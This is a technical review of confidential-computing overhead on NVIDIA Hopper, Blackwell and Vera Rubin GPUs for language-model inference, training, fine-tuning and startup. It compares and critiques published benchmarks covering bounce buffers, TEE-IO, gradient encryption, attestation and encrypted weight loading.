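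These invented numbers are close to the losses Yin and Wang reported, about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the B300. In their matched tests, confidential throughput was 1.55 to 3.80 times as high on the B300 as on the RTX PRO 6000, but the tests used different builds of vLLM, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the difference in hardware.

Restoring the KV cache from CPU memory shows the same effect. In confidential mode, the B300 delivered the first token 1.74 times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000. Without protection, it would have been about 2.8 times as fast.

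### Blackwell compared with Hopper

Verma and Drean found lower overhead on Hopper than on Blackwell. For busy servers running unmodified software, they suggest planning for about 14% overhead on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell. They attribute the difference to kernel launches, which slow down more on Blackwell, and to the loss of multicast, which Blackwell's confidential mode disables. They think NVIDIA can fix the launch slowdown but regard the loss of multicast as structural.

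Multicast cannot explain the difference on a single GPU, because there is no other GPU to exchange data with. Yin and Wang's tests of Qwen3.6-27B on one H200 and one B300 help identify the cause.

| Schedule and mode | H200 (tokens/s) | B300 (tokens/s) | Gain from the newer GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, unprotected | 3,497 | 4,522 | 29% |
| Asynchronous, confidential | 3,106 | 3,550 | 14% |
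| Synchronous, unprotected | 3,174 | 4,153 | 31% |
| Synchronous, confidential | 3,133 | 4,104 | 31% |

With vLLM's default asynchronous schedule, the loss nearly doubles between the two GPUs, from 11% to 21%. Upgrading a confidential server would therefore bring only about half the speed gain of upgrading an unprotected one. With the synchronous schedule, the loss is about 1% on both GPUs, and the upgrade brings the full 31% speed gain.

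A fixed delay per step explains only part of the increase in overhead under the default schedule. With 128 requests in progress, confidential mode added about 4.6 milliseconds per step on the H200. The same delay would cause a 14% loss on the B300, whose steps are shorter, but the delay grew to about 7.8 milliseconds and the loss was 21%. Something in the asynchronous schedule adds more time on Blackwell, and slower launches are one possible cause.

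These are single runs, and the H200 and B300 may not have used the same version of vLLM. Still, the near-identical results under the synchronous schedule are evidence that Blackwell's hardware need not have higher overhead on a single GPU. The increase seems to depend largely on how the serving program schedules its work. Even so, moving an unmodified vLLM server from Hopper to Blackwell in mid-2026 would have raised the overhead.

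### Direct encrypted access to GPU memory transfers

TEE-IO is a more thorough fix than patching the serving software, because it removes the bounce buffer. Setting it up takes several steps:

1. A trusted manager on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and opens a secure session with it. Williams, in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*, explains that AMD runs this manager as firmware on a coprocessor, while Intel runs it as software in a protected CPU mode.
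2. The manager installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link. The hardware can then encrypt everything that crosses it, using a standard called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE).
3. The manager locks the GPU's configuration. The VM checks the GPU's identity and firmware, then accepts it as trusted. This exchange follows the TDISP protocol.
4. The IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device can reach, starts allowing the GPU into the VM's private memory.

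Only the last step removes the bounce buffer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs, notes that after this step data no longer needs to pass through shared pages or be encrypted by software. A server that has completed only the first two steps has a more secure link but still copies data through the bounce buffer.

TEE-IO should greatly speed up bulk copies, which currently run at about a fifth of their unprotected speed. Background copies might also stop blocking the CPU thread, since the CPU would have nothing to decrypt. The effect on kernel launches is harder to predict. Verma and Drean found that most of the added launch time comes from set-up before the encryption, which TEE-IO might not remove. TEE-IO would not change the overhead of NVLink encryption, because that traffic does not cross PCIe.

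TDISP could also help clusters. Asad and Grunseid point out that if the GPU and the network card both support it, the card could again move data directly to and from GPU memory, which confidential mode currently blocks.

### Capable hardware and working systems

Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for TEE-IO, but a working system also needs support in the CPU and in the software on both sides. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must support passing the encrypted traffic.

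The main Blackwell benchmarks from mid-2026 all measured the older path. Asad and Grunseid say TDISP support was not yet shipping on their system, and Yin and Wang leave it to future work. Verma and Drean tested bounce buffers and were waiting for TDISP support in Linux and elsewhere. NVIDIA does not name the transfer path in its benchmark, but it describes copies that still block and a worker thread that hides the delay. Its host ran Linux 6.17 and its VM Linux 6.8, both older than the first standard Linux version with any of the necessary code.

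That version was Linux 6.19. Williams describes the addition as link encryption for AMD's system only, although three vendors had written implementations. The addition contained only a skeleton for the later steps, in which a VM accepts a device.

*PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists four phases of AMD's work: link encryption, locking and accepting the device, direct access to private memory, and fuller attestation. The February 2026 patches cover the second phase, but the speed gain depends on the third.

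Intel's version, TDX Connect, was further behind in Linux. This matters because the main Blackwell studies all used Intel processors. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a series of 31 patches submitted in March, covered only link encryption. It targeted Linux 7.1, a goal Xu called "quite aggressive". Reviewers were still discussing the patches in the thread *coco/tdx-host* in July.

A cloud provider can offer TEE-IO before the public Linux code is complete by adding the unfinished patches to its own version. But *CVM-Store* (2026), an October paper on storage for confidential VMs, still describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". As of December 2026, no one has published a measurement of a language model running on a GPU over TEE-IO, so its effect on overhead is still a forecast.

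### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says confidential computing covers them all. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection between the processors. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" across the rack, which it attributes to NVLink and to NVLink-C2C, its direct link between CPU and GPU.

The slow path on current servers is PCIe, so a faster, hardware-encrypted link to the CPU could remove much of the delay. Because Vera Rubin has such a link, future TEE-IO results from ordinary PCIe servers may not apply to it. Vera is an Arm processor, so it also depends on Arm software support. Arm's code for letting a confidential VM accept a device, in the patch series *coco/TSM*, was still a request for comments in April 2026.

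As of December 2026, no public benchmark gives the overhead of confidential mode on Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the new system has 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the Blackwell-based GB300 NVL72 on coding agents, but this compares two generations of hardware rather than runs with and without confidential mode.

A much faster GPU would make low percentage overhead harder to achieve. On the B300, confidential mode added 0.36 milliseconds to a 26.6-millisecond step under synchronous scheduling, an increase of 1.4%. If a new GPU ran that step five times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the increase would be 6.8%. For the percentage to fall, NVIDIA would have to shorten the delay by a larger proportion than the step.

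## Training and fine-tuning

Confidential mode reduced training throughput by 10% to 32% on eight recent GPUs, a much larger loss than on a well-configured inference server. The loss should be smaller in training, because training gives a GPU longer stretches of work than decoding does, and the mode's fixed delays should therefore take up a smaller share of the time. An earlier study that emulated the encryption in software found a 41-fold slowdown.

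### Where a training step can lose time

| Part of training | What crosses a protected boundary | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a batch | Text or images, through the bounce buffer | Every step |
| Forward and backward passes | Kernel launches | Thousands of times per step in a large model |
| Combining the GPUs' work | Gradients or partial results, over NVLink | Every step, often in every layer |
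| Updating the weights | Kernel launches | Every step |
| Saving a checkpoint | Weights and optimizer state, through the bounce buffer | Every few hundred or thousand steps |

(A gradient is the set of numbers that tells the program how to change each weight. The optimizer state is the running record of past gradients that the update uses.)

Input batches for language models are small. A sequence of 4,096 tokens takes up about 32 KB at eight bytes per token, while one preprocessed photograph for an image classifier takes up 588 KB. Kernel launches are more likely to add overhead, because training programs often launch kernels one at a time where a serving program would replay a CUDA graph.

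Checkpoints move far more data but happen rarely. None of the training studies below timed one, so the overhead here is an estimate. A common training set-up stores about 14 bytes per parameter, or 574 GB for a 41-billion-parameter model, which is 72 GB on each of eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 GB/s for copies from one B200 to the CPU in confidential mode. If all eight GPUs copy at that speed simultaneously, a checkpoint takes about 7 seconds to reach CPU memory, compared with 1.3 seconds at an unprotected 55 GB/s. With one checkpoint an hour, the difference is about 0.15% of the running time, not counting any extra time for writing to an encrypted disk.

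### Training on one GPU

Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on an H100 for 200 passes through CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. With 64 images per batch, confidential mode reduced throughput by 24% on average and by 36% in the worst case. The average reduction was 7.3% with 1,024 images per batch.

Both batch sizes send the same number of images to the GPU per pass, but the larger one needs a sixteenth as many steps. Most of the slowdown at 64 images must therefore come from delays that recur at every step, such as launches and the fixed part of each copy, rather than from the volume of data. Mixed precision, which speeds up training by doing some arithmetic in 16 bits, made performance worse at small batch sizes because it adds operations.

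*Fastrack* (Wang, Rajat and colleagues, 2024) covers models that need more input data and reports that confidential mode makes training on an H100 "10%-455%" slower. The 10% is an increase in training time, but the 455% is roughly the ratio of time with confidential mode to time without it, so the increase at that end is about 350%.

| Model | Unprotected step | Emulated confidential step | Loss in throughput |
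|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 35.8 ms | 39.5 ms | 9% |
| Two-tower network (recommendations) | 35.6 ms | 85.0 ms | 58% |
| GraphSAGE (graphs) | 8.7 ms | 39.2 ms | 78% |

The team measured these times with its own version of the encryption because NVIDIA does not publish its implementation. The team also ran the models in the H100's real confidential mode, but shows those results only as a chart.

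The emulated times include no overlap between data transfer and computation. For ResNet-50, encrypted transfer takes 3.96 milliseconds per batch instead of 0.31, and the confidential step is longer than the unprotected one by exactly that difference. Training programs normally load the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. A program that did this in confidential mode could hide most of ResNet-50's delay, but GraphSAGE would still spend most of its time waiting for data, because its transfers take 32.6 milliseconds and its computation takes less than 9.

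Wang, Rajat and colleagues propose three changes. The data owner would share a key with the GPU, so that the CPU could pass on data without decrypting and re-encrypting it. The GPU would split each input into 16 pieces and check them in parallel. It would also begin computing before the check finished, holding back the gradients until the data passed the check. In their prototype, ResNet-50 trained as fast as on an unprotected GPU, the two-tower network took 2.7% longer and GraphSAGE took 24.2% longer. They used only one H100 and did not test a language model, which would gain little from faster input.

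### Eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house language models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for large training runs. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split by tensor parallelism. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, split by expert parallelism.

| Model and number format | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Increase in step time | Loss in throughput |
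|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% | 12% |
| Dense, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 10% |

The paper's headline for training is "10 to 13%", which leaves out the FP8 result.

FP8 stores numbers in half the space of bf16 and should make matrix multiplication faster. Asad and Grunseid attribute its higher overhead to this speedup, reasoning that the exchanges between GPUs stay the same size while the rest of the step gets shorter, so encrypting them takes a larger share of the step. Their measurements contradict this explanation, because the FP8 step was 4% longer than the bf16 step even without protection. The time added by protection also rose from 1.85 seconds with bf16 to 3.5 seconds with FP8, when it should have stayed the same if the exchanges did.

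Some part of FP8 training itself must be slower in confidential mode. This version, delayed scaling, tracks the largest recent values in each layer to decide how to scale numbers to fit in eight bits. This adds small kernels and small exchanges between GPUs, both of which have a fixed delay in confidential mode. At 31 µs per launch, the figure for an eight-GPU confidential VM, more than 50,000 extra launches per step would be needed to account for the additional 1.65 seconds. A 14-second step might contain that many, but the paper doesn't report the number.

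Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training, which is right for this set-up. FP8 was no faster than bf16 with protection on or off, and with it on, FP8 steps took 14% longer. A better-tuned FP8 run that was faster than bf16 without protection might still be faster with it.

They attribute the whole training overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but slower links alone probably can't explain it. In their link tests, encryption cut all-reduce speed by 16%, so each exchange takes 19% longer. For that to add 1.85 seconds, about 10 of the unprotected bf16 step's 13.95 seconds would have to go to exchanges that don't overlap with computation. But the step's arithmetic would take around 5.6 seconds at the speed Yin and Wang measured for large matrix multiplications on a B300, which leaves only 8.4 seconds for everything else. Launch delays and the fixed delay on each exchange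 presumably account for some of the remaining overhead.

### Why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which needs much less memory. Verma and Drean tested both methods on eight-GPU servers, with one run per mode and typically 80 to 100 measured steps after a warm-up.

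| Server and model | Method | Loss in throughput | Increase in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| H200, Gemma 4 31B | Full | 18.0% | 22% |
| B300, Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |
| B300, Llama 3.3 70B | Full | 21.0% | 27% |

LoRA reduces the computation in each step but not the coordination around it. In full fine-tuning, the arithmetic has three roughly equal parts: the forward pass, carrying the error back through the layers, and calculating the change to each weight. LoRA still needs the first two but skips nearly all of the third. It launches about as many kernels as full fine-tuning, or more, because its added matrices need their own.

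A rough calculation supports this for the B300. If confidential mode adds the same number of seconds to both methods, the percentages imply that an unprotected LoRA step takes 63% as long as a full fine-tuning step, close to the two-thirds expected from the arithmetic. The H200 figures imply 46%, so on that GPU either the LoRA step was even shorter relative to a full step, or confidential mode added more time to it. Verma and Drean do not publish the step times needed to tell which.

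The table does not show whether Blackwell is better or worse than Hopper for training, because the two servers ran different models with different training recipes. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, so its steps contain more arithmetic per token. The results are also mixed, since the B300 lost less than the Hopper server with LoRA but more with full fine-tuning.

The H200 training runs lost 18% and 32% of their performance even though Hopper does not encrypt the links between its GPUs. Training can therefore suffer a large performance loss without link encryption, and launches and other fixed delays may contribute more to the B200 results than Asad and Grunseid's explanation allows.

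LoRA usually remains faster than full fine-tuning with protection, despite its higher overhead. On the B300, this holds if LoRA is more than 1.12 times as fast as full fine-tuning without protection. On the H200, the threshold is 1.21.

### The 41-fold slowdown

The largest training slowdowns come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, a 2025 University of Southern California study by Lee, Wang and colleagues. They report that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long with confidential computing as without it, on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

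The study examined data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then average their gradients with ring all-reduces. PyTorch, the software used here, collects gradients in a bucket during the backward pass and starts an all-reduce whenever the bucket is full, so that the exchange overlaps with the remaining computation. Without protection, the exchanges take up at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's training step.

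Encryption adds work to each of these exchanges. The number of cryptographic operations per GPU follows from the way the ring works:

1. A ring all-reduce on n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) rounds.
2. In each round, a GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. That makes 4(n − 1) operations per all-reduce.
3. If a training step needs k all-reduces, the total is 4k(n − 1).

GPT-2 XL needs 142 all-reduces per step, so the total on four GPUs is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704. ResNet-50 needs only five, for a total of 60. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL's total rises to 3,976, and the reported slowdown roughly doubles to 81.8 times.

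The count is sound, but the slowdown also depends on how long each operation takes. Lee and colleagues could not measure that on real hardware because NVIDIA had not released drivers that let one confidential VM use several GPUs with encrypted links. Instead, they wrote the encryption as ordinary GPU programs and added it to unprotected training.

To check this substitute, they compared it with real confidential mode on a single H100. Times differed by an average of 1.3% for the language models, and by 13% and 16% for the two image models. But a single GPU exchanges no gradients, so the test did not cover the operation that causes nearly all of the predicted slowdown. Even for input transfer, which the test did cover, the close match for language models is weak evidence, because these models send so little input to the GPU that almost any encryption speed would have produced a similar total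 time. The substitute was less accurate for the image models, which send more input.

The study's figures imply that its emulated encryption ran at no more than about 2.3 GB/s. Unprotected steps lasted at least 0.2 seconds, so a 41.6-fold slowdown added at least 8 seconds per step, or nearly 5 milliseconds for each of 1,704 operations. Each operation handles 11 MB, a quarter of a 44 MB bucket. On real B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted all-reduces at 156 GB/s.

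Measurements on later hardware rule out the emulation's prediction of an average 16-fold slowdown on eight GPUs. Eight-GPU training steps took 11–24% longer on the B200s and 22–48% longer in Tinfoil's tests. The largest bandwidth loss in the B200 link tests was 18%, so even a step consisting entirely of large exchanges would take only about 22% longer. These training runs used other models and, on the B200s, other ways of dividing the work, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. Nobody has published a rerun of GPT-2 XL on real confidential hardware.

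In effect, the study models a design that NVIDIA never shipped, in which ordinary GPU programs, rather than dedicated hardware, encrypt the data sent over the links between GPUs. Lee and colleagues knew of Hopper's eight-GPU mode but set it aside because it relies on the links being secure and requires all eight GPUs.

The workload was also extreme in how little it processed between gradient exchanges. In each step of training GPT-2 XL, each GPU processed one example from a collection of short sentences, and the GPUs then exchanged about 6 GB of gradients. Developers normally process many more tokens between exchanges, if necessary by accumulating gradients over several small batches. Accumulating over sixteen batches would cut the number of exchanges per example to a sixteenth.

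### Larger buckets and sharded training

Lee and colleagues reduced the slowdown by making the buckets larger, which requires changing one PyTorch setting, `bucket_cap_mb`. Encrypting a larger bucket took only slightly longer, so making fewer exchanges reduced the total encryption time.

| Bucket setting | All-reduces per step | Size of each | Relative time per exchange | Total, default = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
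| Default | 145 | 44 MB | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 MB | 49 | 123 MB | 1.08 | 36 |
| 200 MB | 26 | 246 MB | 1.24 | 22 |
| 400 MB | 9 | 430 MB | 1.60 | 10 |
| 800 MB | 8 | 861 MB | 2.69 | 15 |

At the best setting, 400 MB, GPT-2 XL took 1.62 times as long with protection as without it on two GPUs, and 3.03 times as long on four.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Nine exchanges of 430 MB total 3.9 GB, while every other row totals 6 to 7 GB, even though a larger bucket does not shrink the model's gradients. The paper also reports that the larger bucket made four-GPU training 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold. The larger bucket clearly reduces the slowdown, but by how much is uncertain.

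Larger buckets would save much less time on real hardware. In Verma and Drean's tests, confidential mode added 10–15 µs to each exchange between Blackwell GPUs. For 142 all-reduces, that is about 2 milliseconds, or 1% of a 0.2-second step. Larger buckets could save most of that time, but they also delay the first exchange and leave less computation to overlap with it. The default bucket size is probably fine unless a test on the actual server shows otherwise.

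Sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed, had much lower overhead in the emulation. For GPT-2 XL on two GPUs, encryption made each step take 21% longer, which cut throughput by 17%. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower overhead to smaller exchanges, since each GPU sends only its own share of the weights and gradients, but the number of exchanges seems a better explanation. Sharded training normally moves about one and a half times as much data as ordinary data-parallel training, because the GPUs must gather the weights twice, but in this test it needed only five exchanges per step instead of 142. The 21% figure depends on the same slow emulated encryption as the 41-fold figure, so it is no more reliable as a forecast for real GPUs.

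### Training across several machines

The largest models train on many servers at once. In confidential mode, the network card cannot read GPU memory directly, so gradients sent between servers pass through the CPU and a bounce buffer at each end, as a KV cache does.

Chrapek and colleagues write that this caps throughput at 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s on non-confidential machines. For the 3 GB/s they cite Yang and colleagues, who measured 3.03 GB/s for copies between a CPU and an H100 in the same server, not for transfers over a network. Such copies are one stage of the route between machines, and newer servers make them at 10 GB/s or more. On current hardware, the gap between confidential and non-confidential throughput is therefore likely to be smaller than thirteenfold, provided nothing else on the route is slower.

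If two eight-GPU servers each hold a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and average their 16-bit gradients once per step, each GPU has to send about 10 GB to its counterpart in the other server.

| Speed per GPU | Time to send the gradients | Share of a 13.95-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 GB/s (unprotected) | 0.3 s | 2% |
| 10 GB/s | 1.0 s | 7% |
| 3 GB/s | 3.4 s | 24% |

With many servers in a ring, each GPU would send nearly twice as much. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass could hide some of this time, though copies that block the CPU would make that harder. The confidential servers must also encrypt their network traffic. Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a standard way to do this. A company that already encrypts traffic between its machines would have this overhead even without confidential mode.

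LoRA should have the lowest overhead when training spans several servers, even though it has the highest within one server. If each server holds a full copy of the model, only the gradients of the small added matrices have to cross the network, and these are often less than a hundredth the size of the gradients sent in full fine-tuning.

None of these studies measured a training run across machines. Asad and Grunseid left traffic between servers out of their tests. Lee and colleagues tested up to eight GPUs and expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond that. A developer planning a confidential run on dozens of servers therefore has no published overhead figure to plan with, and would first need to time the gradient exchange between two machines.

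## Startup time: attestation, key release and loading encrypted weights

Confidential computing lengthens several stages of startup and adds two more, attestation and key release. Unlike the overheads covered so far, which recur with every token or training step, this delay occurs once, so the added time per request shrinks the longer a server runs. It is negligible for a service that runs for weeks, but it matters for one that starts servers on demand or frequently changes the model on a GPU.

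A cold start runs from launching the virtual machine (VM) to producing the first token. Nobody has published timings for a complete cold start of a language model on a confidential GPU, but separate studies cover some of the stages. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential VMs Explained*, compared confidential and ordinary VMs on AMD and Intel servers. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, timed attestation and the first token on a confidential H100, and Schambach and colleagues timed attestation on an H200. Yin and Wang timed how long a large model took to load on Blackwell.

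| Stage | With protection | Same test without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a group of GPUs (B300) | 10–20 s | Not published |
| Booting a VM with 64 GB of memory | 15.0–15.9 s | 3.2–4.5 s |
| Using 32 GB of memory for the first time | 28.1–29.1 s | 15.2–17.6 s |
| Starting the GPU driver and its secure session | Not published | Not published |
| Attesting the CPU and one GPU | 1.2–8.3 s | Not needed |
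| Releasing the key | Not published separately | Not needed |
| Decrypting the weights | Not published | Not needed |
| Reading 59 GiB of weights and copying them to the GPU | 8.4–287 s | Not published |
| Compiling kernels and capturing CUDA graphs | Not published | Not published |
| First token from an 8B model, once ready | 32 ms | 23 ms |

The rows come from different machines and some stages can overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

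### Booting the VM

In tests by Misono and colleagues, a confidential VM with 64 GB of memory and eight virtual processors took 10 to 13 seconds longer to boot than an ordinary one, an increase of 231% on AMD and 394% on Intel. Bodea and colleagues found a similar difference on AMD, where the confidential VM took 18.1 seconds and the ordinary one 6.5. The two teams share members, so the second result is not fully independent confirmation.

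A confidential VM's boot time also grows with its memory. With 256 GB, the AMD VM took 30.8 seconds and the Intel one 24.0, while ordinary VMs still took about 5. Most of the growth on AMD came before the VM ran any code, because the host first separates the VM's memory from its own. At the same rate of increase, a VM with 1 TB, which AI servers often have, would take about 94 seconds on AMD and 57 on Intel. However, these test VMs had no GPU. A VM with direct access to a GPU normally has to reserve all its memory at boot even without protection, so the difference between confidential and ordinary VMs may be smaller on an AI server.

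Boot time also depends on software. The same AMD machine booted a 64 GB confidential VM in 9.2 seconds with an earlier Linux version, which handled memory differently, and in 15.0 seconds with the later one.

Some startup work happens after boot, because a confidential VM must accept each page of memory before using it. Acceptance confirms that the host has not mapped the page somewhere else. In Misono's test, filling 32 GB for the first time took 10.5 seconds longer on AMD than in an ordinary VM and 13.9 seconds longer on Intel. The second time, the difference was under 5%. A program that reads 59 GiB of weights into unaccepted memory could therefore take an extra 19 to 26 seconds, although parallel threads should shorten this.

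### Starting the GPU

On a B300 server, the host divides the GPUs into groups before it boots the VMs that will use them. Yin and Wang report that activating or deactivating a group takes 10 to 20 seconds per tenant. They give no time for a non-confidential VM, but host software sets up the same switches for both kinds of VM, so much of this delay may be unrelated to encryption.

The driver inside the VM then authenticates the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with it. None of these studies times that step. The serving program must also open at least one CUDA context. Opening each context took about 0.65 seconds in Yin and Wang's tests, assuming their eight contexts opened one after another. Again, there is no unprotected figure for comparison.

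### Attestation

Published attestation times range from 4 milliseconds to 8 seconds, mainly because they cover different amounts of work. The shortest times cover only the processor's signed report. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) gives about 4.4 milliseconds for one report on an AMD processor. The processor makes reports one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests took 44 milliseconds. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) calls attestation time marginal, at under 10 milliseconds, but takes the figure from earlier work on CPUs.

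A GPU makes the process longer. Gu and colleagues describe the steps on NVIDIA hardware:

1. The verifier checks the certificates that identify the GPU as a genuine NVIDIA device.
2. It fetches a signed report from the GPU with 64 records, each containing a hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as the firmware.
3. It compares the records with the expected values for that driver and firmware.
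4. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The verifier may also have to contact NVIDIA's servers to get the expected values and to check that no certificate has been revoked.

Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a TDX VM and an H200 took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. Their verifier ran on the same machine, where Intel's certificates were already stored. It skipped the signature check on the CPU's report because the test system used pre-production keys, and it ignored some GPU measurements it did not recognize. A production system would probably take longer.

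Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest an AMD VM and an H100 through a service reached over HTTPS. Network delays may explain part of the difference, but their measurement also covers the system's own runtime software. For planning, 1 to 8 seconds is a reasonable range for one GPU. None of these studies measured the time to attest all eight GPUs in a server.

Some operators repeat attestation while the server runs. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) does so about every 72 minutes. An 8.3-second check would take 0.2% of that interval, and the server can keep running during it. According to NVIDIA, attestation adds no delay to individual requests.

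### Releasing the key

A customer who wants to keep a model secret stores its weights encrypted and releases the key only after attestation succeeds. In the *Decentralized Compute* system, a key broker compares the VM's measurements with values recorded in advance. If they match, the broker sends a disk key that only that VM can use. Otherwise, the launch stops and the disk stays encrypted.

The closest published timing is in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026). They built a service on Intel CPUs in which the owner of a LoRA adapter and the user each verify the VM before sending it secrets. Setting up a verified connection took a median of 139 milliseconds, including 73 for attestation. The message that delivers the key is under 200 bytes, so sending it should take little more than one network round trip. But its arrival also triggers model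 loading, and Li and colleagues do not time key delivery and loading separately.

### Reading, checking and decrypting the weights

None of the studies separately measures the time a confidential GPU server spends decrypting stored weights. *FlexServe* (2026) measured decryption on a mobile system, which is only loosely comparable. Decrypting the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during prefill raised computation time from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds, or about 18%.

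A server CPU should be much faster. At the 3.36 GB/s that Yang and colleagues measured on one core, 59 GiB would take 19 seconds. Eight cores could do it in under 3 seconds if the work divided evenly and the disk kept up. An operator serving a public model such as GPT-OSS-120B can skip this step because its weights are not secret.

Public weights still need checking, since a malicious host could swap in a different model. Bodea and colleagues report that attesting a model, which involves hashing its files, took 15.6 seconds. If this was the 8-bit Llama model from their other tests, about 8.5 GB, attestation ran at roughly 0.5 GB/s. At that speed, 59 GiB of weights would take almost two minutes, far longer than attesting the hardware. Hashing several files in parallel would help, and an operator can store the result for later starts.

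Li and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to compare two weight loaders that check every file against an approved hash. One passes the checked bytes directly to the inference software, while the other lets the software reopen the file by name, which gives an attacker a chance to replace the file after the check.

Over 12 boots, the direct method took 1.08 times as long as the other, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30. Median loading times were 6.17 and 5.62 seconds. The interval includes 1, so the test does not show that either method is slower. The 8% difference also does not measure how long it takes to check the weights, because both loaders check them. Measuring that would require a third loader that skips the check.

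The loaders differed much more clearly in security. When the researchers replaced the weights after the check, none of the 180 outputs changed with the first loader, and all of them changed with the second. Both loaders were safe on a read-only disk image, where nobody could replace the files.

In the same study, the protected service was 0.94% slower than direct inference once it was running. Both ran inside the same TDX VM, so the slowdown comes from networking and request handling, not memory encryption. It ranged from 2.2% for the shortest requests to 0.5% for the longest.

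### Loading GPT-OSS-120B

The way a program loads weights can matter more than any other part of startup. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B (59 GiB of weights in 15 files) with five versions of the loading software. All runs used confidential mode.

| Loader | B300 | RTX PRO 6000 | Average speed on B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s | 0.2 GB/s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s | 1.1 GB/s |
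| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| Pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Pool opened in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 GB/s |

The default loader processes the weights in sequence and sends them through one context. With eight threads, it can prepare several parts of the model at once. The fastsafetensors library avoids many small copies by moving large blocks of each file to the GPU and separating them into individual tensors there.

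The fourth version gives each of eight workers its own context, so they can encrypt and copy different files in parallel. The GPU then copies the data internally to where vLLM expects it. But contexts are slow to open and close. For eight workers, creating them took 5.2 seconds, closing them took 3.9 and reserving memory took 0.3, a total of 9.4 seconds per load.

The last version opens the pool before loading begins and closes it in the background afterwards. Removing 9.4 seconds from the 20.0-second load would leave 10.6, so this change accounts for most of the improvement to 8.4 seconds. The workers still have to open their contexts, so a real cold start is shorter by those 9.4 seconds only if the server opens them while doing something else, such as reading files from disk. Yin and Wang label the 8.4-second result "warm", which may mean that the files were already in CPU memory. A first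 load from disk could take longer.

The speedup depends on reusing contexts. A version that opened new contexts for every file took 253.7 seconds, barely faster than the default. Yin and Wang attribute this to the time spent opening and closing them. But even if the loader had opened and closed all eight contexts for each of the 15 files, that would account for only 141 seconds, so something else must also have slowed it.

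The "34x model-load slowdown" in Yin and Wang's abstract compares the slowest and fastest loaders, both with protection on, so it does not measure the overhead of protection. They publish no load time for the same model without protection.

At their copy speeds, moving 59 GiB to a B300 takes 1.1 seconds unprotected (55.5 GB/s) and 5.6 seconds in confidential mode (11.3 GB/s). Encrypted copying at full speed therefore adds about 4.5 seconds, less than 2% of the default loader's 287 seconds. The rest must come from reading and parsing files, accepting memory, or copying in small, inefficient pieces. An unprotected server would share some of those delays, but the tests do not show how many.

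The fast loader probably gained as much from preparing files in parallel as from encrypting them in parallel. It took 8.4 seconds, longer than the estimated 5.6 seconds one context would need at its top speed, which suggests that extra bandwidth alone does not explain its advantage.

### From loaded weights to the first token

After the weights are loaded, the serving program still has to compile kernels, measure how much memory is left for the KV cache and capture its CUDA graphs. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) lists these stages for ordinary servers. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), starting the serving program usually takes up most of the wait for the first token in a cold start.

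None of these studies compares the stages with and without confidential mode. This is the largest gap in the evidence on startup, since these stages can be long even on an unprotected server. They are likely to take longer in confidential mode, because the program launches many kernels for the first time, before it has any graphs to replay. Autotuning may also give poor results if it relies on CUDA's event timers.

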